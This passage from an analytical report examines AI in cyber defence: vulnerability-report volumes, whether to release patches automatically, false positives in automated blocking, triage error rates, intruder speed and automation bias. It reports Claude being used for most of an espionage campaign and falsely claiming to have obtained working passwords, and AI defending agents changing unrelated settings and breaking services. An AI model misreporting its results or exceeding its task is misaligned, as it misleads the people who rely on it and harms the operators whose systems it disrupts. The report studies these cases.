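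The security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed in early September, when the dashboard showed 421. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 217 fixes in the ledger by November and calls the increase of 15 in two months damning, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The dashboard is therefore probably closer to the truth, though Anthropic should explain the gap. Even by the dashboard's figures, Claude found about 57 new possible flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

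VulnCheck also doubts the dashboard's figure that 94 per cent of reviewed findings are real, given that the ledger lists about 1,670 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The figure and the ledger can be consistent, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. The 94 per cent therefore shows that Claude seldom invents bugs, but it doesn't measure how many reports are worth reading, which maintainers also want to know.

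Severity ratings are a better guide to that. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two highest categories and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. A high figure for Claude is expected because Anthropic chooses which findings to report partly by their severity, but the maintainers still disagreed with a large share of its ratings.

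### What the reports are like for maintainers

For some projects the reports have been very useful. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

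Both organisations have paid security staff. The results were worse for curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. According to Garrity's summary, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos: three false alarms, one bug with no effect on security, and one real vulnerability. Security researchers have studied curl closely for years, so it may have fewer flaws left for a model to find.

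Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Several told the company that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Even a correct report creates work, because someone has to reproduce the flaw, find its cause, write or check the patch, prepare a release and perhaps publish a warning. In a small project, one person may have to do all of this in their spare time.

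In October Anthropic began offering projects a free scanning service that sends them reports as soon as the model has written them, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and notes that many projects are overwhelmed. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to validate the reports. Maintainers choose whether to join, but early figures from curl suggest how much work this may involve. Of 34 published reports, curl found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. About one in four of the assessed reports was therefore a vulnerability, which might still make the service useful to a project with time to spare.

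A report with a correct patch would save maintainers much of this work. A plausible but wrong patch might take more of their time than no patch, because they would have to find the real cause and work out why the proposed change doesn't fix it.

### Releasing a patch at once or waiting for review

Suppose the image library has a patch that passes every automatic check, and an expert could review it in two weeks. Suppose also that each day the flaw stays open carries a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack that would cost the shop 500,000 euros. Waiting two weeks would then cost the shop an average of 14 × 0.001 × 500,000 = 7,000 euros.

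Suppose that 40 per cent of such patches are wrong, roughly the share in Zhang and colleagues' review. Half of the wrong ones leave the flaw open, and the other half fix it but break something else, at a cost of 20,000 euros. Releasing the patch immediately removes the risk of attack in 80 per cent of cases, which saves 5,600 euros on average. It also breaks something else in 20 per cent of cases, which causes average damage of 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 euros. Immediate release is therefore slightly better in this invented case. If the daily chance of an attack were ten times smaller, immediate release would save only 560 euros, and waiting would be much better.

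The example understates one risk of immediate release because it assumes that a patch that leaves the flaw open is no worse than having no patch for those two weeks. In practice, maintainers close the report and users believe they are safe, so the flaw may stay open for years.

The main argument for automatic release is the risk of attack while a fix waits. Anthropic argues that models like Mythos make it much faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws, which makes every delay more dangerous. It advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. Anthropic sells tools for this work, but its view has some independent support. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people do find the same flaws. Human review is also the scarcest resource in all these programmes, so a neglected library may get no patch at all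 if every patch must be reviewed first.

However, most flaws never seem to be attacked. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. This doesn't measure the risk of leaving a flaw open, because many of the 442 had patches and some attacks go unnoticed. Still, it suggests that many flaws can wait two weeks for someone to review the fix carefully, provided someone can tell which ones. Claude's severity ratings are not yet good enough to identify them on their own.

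The strongest reason for human sign-off is that experts often rejected patches that had passed every automatic check. A person reviews CodeMender's fixes, Claude Security's proposals and the patches that follow Glasswing's reports, so these programmes do not show how automatic release would work in practice. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge worked without human help, but no real users depended on their patches for the planted flaws.

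Automatic release seems easier to defend for a company's own website than for a library that others rely on. If the shop patches its own website and the photos turn blue, it can restore the old version within minutes. The image library's maintainers cannot do that for the thousands of companies that have installed their update. They can release it in stages, but a company that has built its own product on the faulty version will need another update, and so will its customers.

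Users can often protect themselves from a flaw without installing an unreviewed patch. The shop could switch off photo uploads until the maintainers have reviewed the patch, which would annoy a few customers but is easy to reverse. Anthropic also recommends general protections, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at log-in, because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

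## False positives when defences block automatically

A patch can wait two weeks for review, but an automated defence often has to act within seconds. If it acts on a false positive, it does damage even though nobody is attacking.

### From a score to a block

Most detectors produce a score, and software compares the score with a threshold to choose an action. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, describes one way to build a score from several weak signals. Each user or device has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a new signal with weight *w* changes it to

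1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose the accountant's log-in from abroad has a weight of 0.5 and the copying of thousands of files has a weight of 0.6. The risk rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is above the 0.7 at which Canale's system raises an alert. Rules that fire often count for less. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires twenty times a day has a third of the weight it would have if it rarely fired.

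The formula treats the two signals as separate pieces of evidence, but a business trip with a deadline would explain both, so a risk of 0.8 doesn't mean that the probability of an attack is 80 per cent.

A team can set a higher threshold for blocks than for alerts. Microsoft describes how its Defender software handled an attack at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines flagged suspicious commands on a computer in the same second. The software spent 102 seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response, then removed the computer from the network 26 seconds later, without approval from anyone at QNET. Customers can change the settings, but Microsoft recommends full automation, and even the level called "semi" lets this kind of containment run without manual approval.

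A false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken block takes effect before any analyst can catch it and can lose an accountant a morning's work. The damage can also spread to people who have nothing to do with the alert. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, give a hypothetical case in which a defence detects a server renaming large numbers of files, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The defence cuts the server off and freezes its account. But the company is moving its files to a new system, with approval, and its customers lose the service.

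### Rare attacks and many false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with everything else that happens on a network, which limits how often a block can be right. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this with Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of events are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of the attacks and a share *f* of the harmless events, then the share of flags that are right is

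*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 100 of a million events are attacks, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. If every flag triggers a block, the system makes 99 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 9 per cent of its blocks are correct. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging such a detector without considering how rare attacks are.

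| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0011% | 99 | 11 | 90% |

Catching the one missed attack would barely help, because only 100 of the 1,100 blocks, or 9 per cent, would be correct. For 90 per cent of blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall roughly ninetyfold, to about 0.0011 per cent.

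Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left ten records. Even if every intrusion record triggers an alarm, a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent means that a third of the alarms are false. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Software that blocks automatically keeps acting on alarms however many have been false.

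A rate of 100 in a million is realistic. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large SOC, where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. A detector had already flagged these alerts as suspicious, so attacks must be an even smaller share of all events.

Coding agents now add to the false alarms because they routinely open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages, much as an intruder does at the start of a break-in. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a company's review of 16.9 million alerts. AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000 of them. Of those 73,000, 94.1 per cent were noise, 5.8 per cent were real risks, such as an agent running with its safeguards off, and only 0.02 per cent, or about fifteen alerts,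 were real attacks.

Defences can reduce false alarms by acting on combinations of signals. Canale compared several methods on a simulated company network with about 415,000 events a day. Fixed patterns applied to one event at a time detected 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined signals about the same user or device, after tuning to the network, detected 63 per cent with 11 false alarms a day, or fewer than three per 100,000 events.

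Even this result depends on how common attacks are. The simulated network had about 36 attacks a day, and the better method found about 23 of them while raising 11 false alarms. If a real network of that size had one attack a week, the same method would raise 77 false alarms a week and find at most one attack.

### When a block is worth its cost

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm the mistakes do. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal wastes resources when attackers are rare, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise points out that, for alerts, a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation do different amounts of harm.

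Decision theory has a standard rule for such choices. Let *q* be the probability that a suspicious event is an attack, *C* the cost of a wrongful block and *L* the loss that a rightful block prevents. Blocking saves *qL* on average and costs (1 − *q*)*C*. It is therefore worthwhile when *qL* is larger than (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a wrongful block costs $50,000 and a correct one prevents a $1 million loss, blocking reduces expected losses when the probability of a real attack is above 50,000 / 1,050,000, or about 5 per cent. If the wrongful block also costs $1 million, for instance because it stops a payment system, the threshold is 50 per cent.

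If each wrong block costs $50,000, even the detector whose blocks are wrong 91 per cent of the time is worth using. Its 99 correct blocks prevent losses of $99 million, and its 1,000 wrong ones cost $50 million. If each wrong block costs $1 million, the wrong ones cost $1 billion, and the company would be far better off without the detector.

The rule also explains why a score can justify an alert but not a block. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, estimates that triage takes five minutes per alert. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a false alert costs $5, so an alert is worth raising even if the chance of a $1 million attack is only one in 200,000. (This assumes that the analyst gets to it in time, which is less likely the more such alerts there are.)

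The three numbers are hard to estimate in practice. *L* is only the damage that an immediate block prevents. If an analyst would have stopped the intruder an hour later, *L* is the damage done in that hour, which may be much less than $1 million. *C* falls if somebody soon notices and lifts the block. Microsoft's device isolation, for example, has a time limit, and staff can end it sooner. But a thousand wrongful blocks in one day may cost much more than a thousand times what one does, because the people who would lift them can't keep up.

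*C* also differs from machine to machine. In the Russian opinion piece *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) argues that the same suspicious activity calls for different responses on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a payment system. Without information about each machine's role, a defence may halt sales or cut the company off from its backups. Many companies have no reliable list of these roles, so they could not set a sensible threshold for each machine even with a very good detector.

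Finally, *q* has to be a real probability. Canale trained a small language model to sort alerts, and every trained version gave every answer a confidence of 0.9. A threshold cannot separate strong cases from weak ones if they all have the same confidence.

### Measured error rates

The main published figure for automatic containment comes from Microsoft, which sells the technology. Microsoft says the detectors behind its containment actions maintain a precision of at least 99 per cent on real production data, meaning that at least 99 of 100 detections are right. At that precision, the expected-cost rule would allow blocking even if a wrongful block did nearly 99 times as much harm as a rightful one prevents.

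Microsoft decides which detections were right by combining machine-learning models, evidence from its other products and expert classification. Those models may share the detector's mistakes, which would then count as successes. But employees who can't log in complain, so large-scale errors would probably come to light. Precision also leaves out every attack the software was not confident enough to act on, so a defence can reach 99 per cent by blocking only in the clearest cases.

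Microsoft has published a lower figure, with better evidence, for alerts that do not trigger blocks. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches existing incidents for signs of attack that other detectors missed. Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1 per cent. Precision was 72.9 per cent for the first stage of an attack, when an intruder gets in, because early signs are few and resemble an unusual but legitimate log-in. Other false positives came from administrators whose normal work resembled an attack, and some came from unclear grades.

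The customers' grades are more independent than Microsoft's own labels, but customers chose which alerts to grade. They may have graded mainly the alerts that annoyed them or those that turned out to matter. These results are for GPT-4.1. Precision rose to 97 per cent in a separate test with the newer GPT-5.4, but that test used ten complex incidents that experts already knew involved an attack, so the agent had few chances to flag an innocent person.

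CrowdStrike reports that its AI triage agrees with its own analysts' decisions more than 98 per cent of the time, and customers can let the AI's verdict trigger containment. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that the AI can tell real attacks from false alarms, because if the analysts dismissed 98 per cent of alerts as false, a program that dismissed every alert would also agree with them 98 per cent of the time. Google Cloud also compares its triage agent's verdicts with those of human experts, but TechInformed notes that Google's announcement gave the number of alerts and the time saved without false-positive rates.

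Elastic, which also sells security software, reports that AI triage in its own security operations centre was right only about 60 per cent of the time when it had just the current alert and a limited set of records.

In researchers' tests, the right answers are better established, but attacks make up a far larger share of cases than they do in real use. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases, which is within the range the benchmark gives for human analysts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every attack in one data set and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless alerts.

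In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network data and had AI agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They took the correct answers from the data set's annotations. Their best design passed 18.4 per cent of the alerts on to analysts, including about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

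The last column of this table applies the base-rate formula to these results, as if each system blocked whatever it flagged on a network where 100 alerts in a million are attacks:

| Test | Share of attacks in the test | Harmless cases flagged | Flags right in the test | Flags right at 100 attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIR-Bench* | 60% | 27% | 84% | 0.04% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 8% | 93% | 0.1% |
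| Tsegai and colleagues, best design | 18% | 1.2% | 95% | 0.8% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because many real alerts are repetitive and easier to dismiss than the test cases. But the false-positive rates would have to be hundreds or thousands of times lower for most blocks to be correct, and tests this small cannot measure rates that low. GPT-5 produced no false positives on the 30 harmless alerts in another data set from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, but with so few alerts, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

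AI triage can also remove false positives before they lead to a block. In Canale's simulation, where the correct labels are known, language models cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3. However, they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Results improved when high-risk alerts went straight to analysts and the model could dismiss others only if it was at least 90 per cent confident. With these limits, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. On three new simulated networks, it missed 4 of 23.

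Tsegai and colleagues found the same weakness. Five common ways of organising a GPT-4.1 agent missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, when they might have searched in the wrong place. The best design missed 3.1 per cent. It adds a second agent that challenges the proposed verdict and a third that decides, and it requires stronger evidence before dismissing an alert.

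That result is less impressive than it looks, partly because Tsegai and colleagues developed the design by studying failures on the same alerts they then tested it on. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert came from either. A fixed instruction to pass on every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than the AI design, and produced no false positives. That instruction would fail on most other networks. The AI design might too, and a test on one recorded attack can't show whether it would.

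Some systems are designed to make blocking safe. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) starts from detectors that trace how programs and files affect each other. Their raw output contained between 62,125 and 95,000 items, nearly all harmless, so blocking any one would almost always have been a mistake. The paper's method shortens the list until 97.98 per cent of the remaining items are real attack steps.

### Trials in which the system only recommends

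A team can run a defence in shadow mode, also called audit mode, to find out how often it would be wrong on the team's own network. The software records which laptops it would have isolated, without isolating them, and people then investigate each case. Microsoft tests new detectors this way before it releases them widely. Kang and colleagues include evidence from shadow mode among the conditions in SecODD, their framework for deciding when a defence may act alone.

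Such a trial has the right mixture of attacks and ordinary work, which test sets lack, but it can take a long time. If the software recommends 300 blocks and all of them are right, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its blocks would be wrong. A large company with ten recommendations a day would reach 300 in a month. The online shop, with perhaps one a month, would need 25 years, so it has to rely on a supplier's figures from other people's networks.

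Somebody also has to establish what happened in each case, preferably before seeing the AI's verdict, as in code review. And the trial doesn't measure what a block would have broken. A team may learn that the software would have isolated a server by mistake without learning that the warehouse's label printers depend on that server.

A detector's false-positive rate can also rise after a trial. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of data and set its threshold to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the detector remained almost as good at ranking malicious files above harmless ones, but it wrongly flagged 0.35 per cent of harmless files in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. If 100 in a million events were attacks, a rise from 0.1 to 0.62 per cent would reduce the share of blocks that were correct from 9 to under 2 per cent.

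New software can raise the false positive rate much more. Another detector in the study, which reads the raw contents of files, flagged 0.09 per cent of harmless programs built with tools represented in its training data and 29.9 per cent of those built with a set of tools that was not. If a company changes software supplier after the trial, its defence could therefore block programs that everyone needs.

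People's work also changes. In the review published by The Hacker News, alerts triggered by AI tools rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. A trial that ended in February would have included very little of the activity that triggered the June alerts.

Updating the detector helps, but an update can improve some decisions while making others worse (*STRAL*, 2026). After a major update, the old trial is no longer good evidence, and the team may need to repeat it. Canale recommends watching how many alerts the threshold produces between trials, which doesn't require investigating individual cases. A sudden rise suggests either an attack or a detector that no longer fits the network. An adversary may also try to provoke wrongful blocks.

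### A wrongful block and a faulty update

In September 2026, Microsoft Defender blocked ordinary Google addresses after mistaking them for malware. According to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026), the cause was a classification error in Safe Links, the part of Defender that checks web links. Users couldn't reach their search results until Microsoft dealt with the error. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* describes the problem as brief.

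A list of sites that the software may not block without asking a person might have prevented this, since Google's addresses are among the best known on the internet. But exemptions also weaken protection against real attacks. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular accounts and devices from automatic containment but advises against it for this reason.

The incident became news because one error affected many organisations at once. When a defence wrongly isolates one accountant's laptop, the company has little reason to tell anyone, so nobody can estimate from news reports how often this happens.

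A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. People sometimes cite the outage as an example of automated defence going wrong, but Kang and colleagues note that it was not a false positive that led to containment. The software had not mistaken anyone for an attacker, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the outage.

Staged release could have limited the damage. If a supplier sends each update to 1 per cent of computers and waits an hour, someone can stop an update that crashes every machine before it reaches the other 99 per cent. Those computers get their protection against new attacks an hour late, which is usually a minor drawback. Staging matters more for crashes than for wrongful blocks, because a supplier can correct a wrong classification centrally, but a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't download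 a correction.

Staged release also helps against some false positives. The first users to lose access to Google would have complained within minutes. Staged release is less useful for mistakes that appear only under particular conditions. A new rule that mistakes accountants' month-end work for data theft could run without trouble on every company computer from the 5th to the 29th, then lock out the whole accounts department on the 30th.

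## How much time people have to intervene, and how well they use it

People can stop an intruder, or a defence that has blocked the wrong person, only if they have enough time and are attentive during it. Security companies publish yearly measurements of how much time people have, though most of these companies also sell faster defences. Attention is harder to measure, but one trial with professional analysts shows fairly precisely where it fails.

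### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's entry and the first move to another computer or a more powerful account. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*. These averages leave out intruders who are stopped before they make such a move.

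Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a much shorter interval for attacks in which one group breaks in and passes its access to another. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first group now often installs the second group's software itself, so the hand-off happens almost on entry. The figure doesn't measure how quickly intruders cross a network. Mandiant saw hand-offs between groups in 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations.

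For software flaws, the usual measure is the time from disclosure to exploitation. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits in which the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Over the same period, the share with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19 to 54 per cent, and only another 4 per cent had one within the next 24 hours. Faster approval of patches would therefore have come too late for many of these flaws.

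The analysis leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. If it sorts flaws by year of disclosure, the recent medians are also too short, because a 2025 flaw that attackers first use in 2027 can't be in the data yet. But other sources also report very short intervals. Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch or public disclosure, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of a published demonstration and another they exploited within 36 hours.

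In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group that it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, at times making several requests per second. At perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, people made decisions such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it and which data to take.

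These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders can't check them. If they are right, even attackers using AI at this pace waited for a person to make the main decisions. The attackers also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

### How fast people respond

A trained analyst can judge a simple case in a couple of minutes. In a Microsoft trial that Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, analysts without AI took 56.9 minutes to sort 25 suspicious emails, or about 2.3 minutes each. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but nobody could open and judge an email in about two seconds, so they are almost certainly minutes.)

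The volume of alerts is a bigger problem than the quality of people's judgement. The average organisation in a survey gets 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to deal with them and investigates 37 per cent, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). If all seven work eight-hour days and do nothing else, they have about two minutes for each alert they investigate. To investigate every alert, they would have to finish each in about 47 seconds.

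Crogl, which sells AI for this work, sponsored the survey. Antipov cites another, by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which organisations receive nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leave 63 per cent unaddressed. Both companies benefit from high figures, and both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their workload, which may differ from the systems' logs.

Many intruders also go unnoticed for days, so the 29 minutes pass long before anyone can decide how to respond. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, according to Positive Technologies. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes espionage groups that seek long-term access and avoid attention by choosing network devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor.

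### Is "machine speed" new?

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the idea that AI has brought attacks to machine speed is marketing. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he points out that self-spreading programs have been too fast for people for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003, SQL Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

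Hutchins accepts that intruders are getting faster but sees little evidence that AI is why. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. CrowdStrike reports an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but that doesn't show that AI made breakouts faster. People still do much of the spreading of an intrusion from one computer to a whole company. Hutchins thinks criminals could have automated this without AI and haven't done so because they already succeed often enough.

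Faster triage also doesn't help much if the rest of the response is slow. In many companies, the security operations centre can raise an incident but has to ask other departments before it shuts anything down, which can take days. Hutchins observes that if the rest of the response takes 30 minutes, an average intruder will act faster than the defenders, even if an AI system judges the alert in a millisecond.

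Hutchins recommends making each break-in less useful to the intruder. Organisations can store passwords where an intruder can't read them, give each computer its own administrator password, use firewalls to stop office computers from connecting to one another, and give employees only the access they need. These measures work however fast the attacker is, because nobody has to notice the attack first.

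For alerts that are rarely false, Hutchins would have ordinary software isolate the computer and lock the account at once. Staff can reconnect the computer later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". This fits the expected-cost rule for blocking, since such alerts are likely to be real and a mistaken block is fairly easy to reverse. Hutchins therefore objects to using AI, but not to acting without a person's approval.

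Hutchins is clearly right about the history and probably right that many companies would gain more from basic precautions than from an AI analyst. The argument that attackers are not using AI much is weaker. Sophos notes that attack records often show no sign of AI even when the attacker used it, so there are likely more such attacks than any company can demonstrate. Anthropic's espionage case also involved the kind of work Hutchins describes as still mostly manual.

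Hutchins's example of AI's limits is also out of date. The example is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended. Newer models have come out since, and the success rate in that test was still rising as the model was given more computation.

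### What waiting for a person costs

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues for removing people from some decisions. AI can gather and sort the evidence almost instantly, but if a person has to approve the response, the defence can only act as fast as that person decides. An attacker who doesn't wait for human approval gains time. The piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation. The mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projection that it will fall below a minute by 2028 is an extrapolation.

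The Cipher Brief also argues that a reviewer who repeats the AI's work removes most of the reason for using AI, while one who doesn't check it adds a delay without making anything safer. It cites a case that didn't involve AI, in which Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to enter changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China. Many of the escorts lacked the skill to judge the changes, so they approved work they didn't understand.

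This leaves out tasks that are much easier to check than to do. An analyst who rings the accountant can learn in a minute whether the log-in was real, without repeating the AI's search through thousands of records. The delay can also be small, since an analyst who is free and decides in two minutes uses about 7 per cent of an average breakout time. The argument is stronger when alerts wait in a queue, and nobody could approve a response to the 27-second breakout in time.

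The Cipher Brief recommends either slowing or narrowing the AI's work until people can really review it, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly. It doesn't call for full autonomy, and it would treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones.

### Contests between AI agents

If defences do act alone, it matters whether they can keep up with attackers that also use AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 23 matches of 15 minutes on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another attacking the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

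| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also kept the other team out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders were significantly more likely to patch something than attackers were to get in (p = 0.019). The difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep services running, or when they had to stop every intrusion as well.

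Mayoral-Vilches, one of the contest's authors, later wrongly described the result as defenders patching 54.3 per cent of vulnerabilities. The figure is the share of teams that patched at least one. The platform doesn't publish how many vulnerabilities its computers have, so the result can't show what share of them was patched.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that attack and defence are equally hard. With so few matches, attackers' success rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below to 22 points above that of defenders who kept services running. The two sides also had different advantages. Defenders started with full administrator access, while attackers had only an address, but keeping intruders out didn't count as a successful defence unless the team also patched something.

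The outages are more relevant to automated containment. According to the match records, 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost points because their services were down, compared with 7 of the 21 that didn't patch. Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and people had to redirect them. Attackers or other faults may have caused some of the outages, but an agent that breaks a company's website while protecting it causes some of the same harm as an attack.

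In a follow-up study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on larger simulated company and military networks. Depending on the network, the attacker reached between 41 and 100 per cent of its targets without defenders, and between 0 and 55 per cent with AI defenders. In one military exercise, the number of computers it took over fell from 16 to none.

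Much of the benefit in that exercise came from protections already in place on the network, and a small model that could run on a company's own machines matched the best model. In a simulated company network, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. It still lost 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender, because it didn't change the passwords and locked itself out. This supports Hutchins's argument, since faster detection didn't help without the right response.

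Both studies had many researchers from Alias Robotics, which builds such agents, so tests by others would be more convincing. Exercise networks also have no real employees whose work a mistaken block would interrupt.

### Automation bias

Even when people have time to intervene, they may not use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system didn't flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by isolating an innocent accountant's laptop on an AI's advice, and an error of omission by never looking at a thief's log-in because no alarm went off.

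Effort is part of the reason. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people checked labels that they were told an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A reliable system may make this worse. Ghanem cites an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s, that operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable. They then have to take over only in rare, difficult cases, for which they are poorly prepared. If an automated defence handles every ordinary intrusion, an analyst may go a year without making a hard decision and then have only a few minutes to make one.

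Researchers disagree about how much expertise and training reduce automation bias. Ghanem reports that Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and that training did little to reduce it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from the United States Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public, and concludes that training can help. But the academy's students may differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

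Whether a study finds automation bias also seems to depend on the kind of experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts doing realistic tasks. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such experiments may therefore exaggerate how careless professional analysts are.

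### When AI clears a real attack

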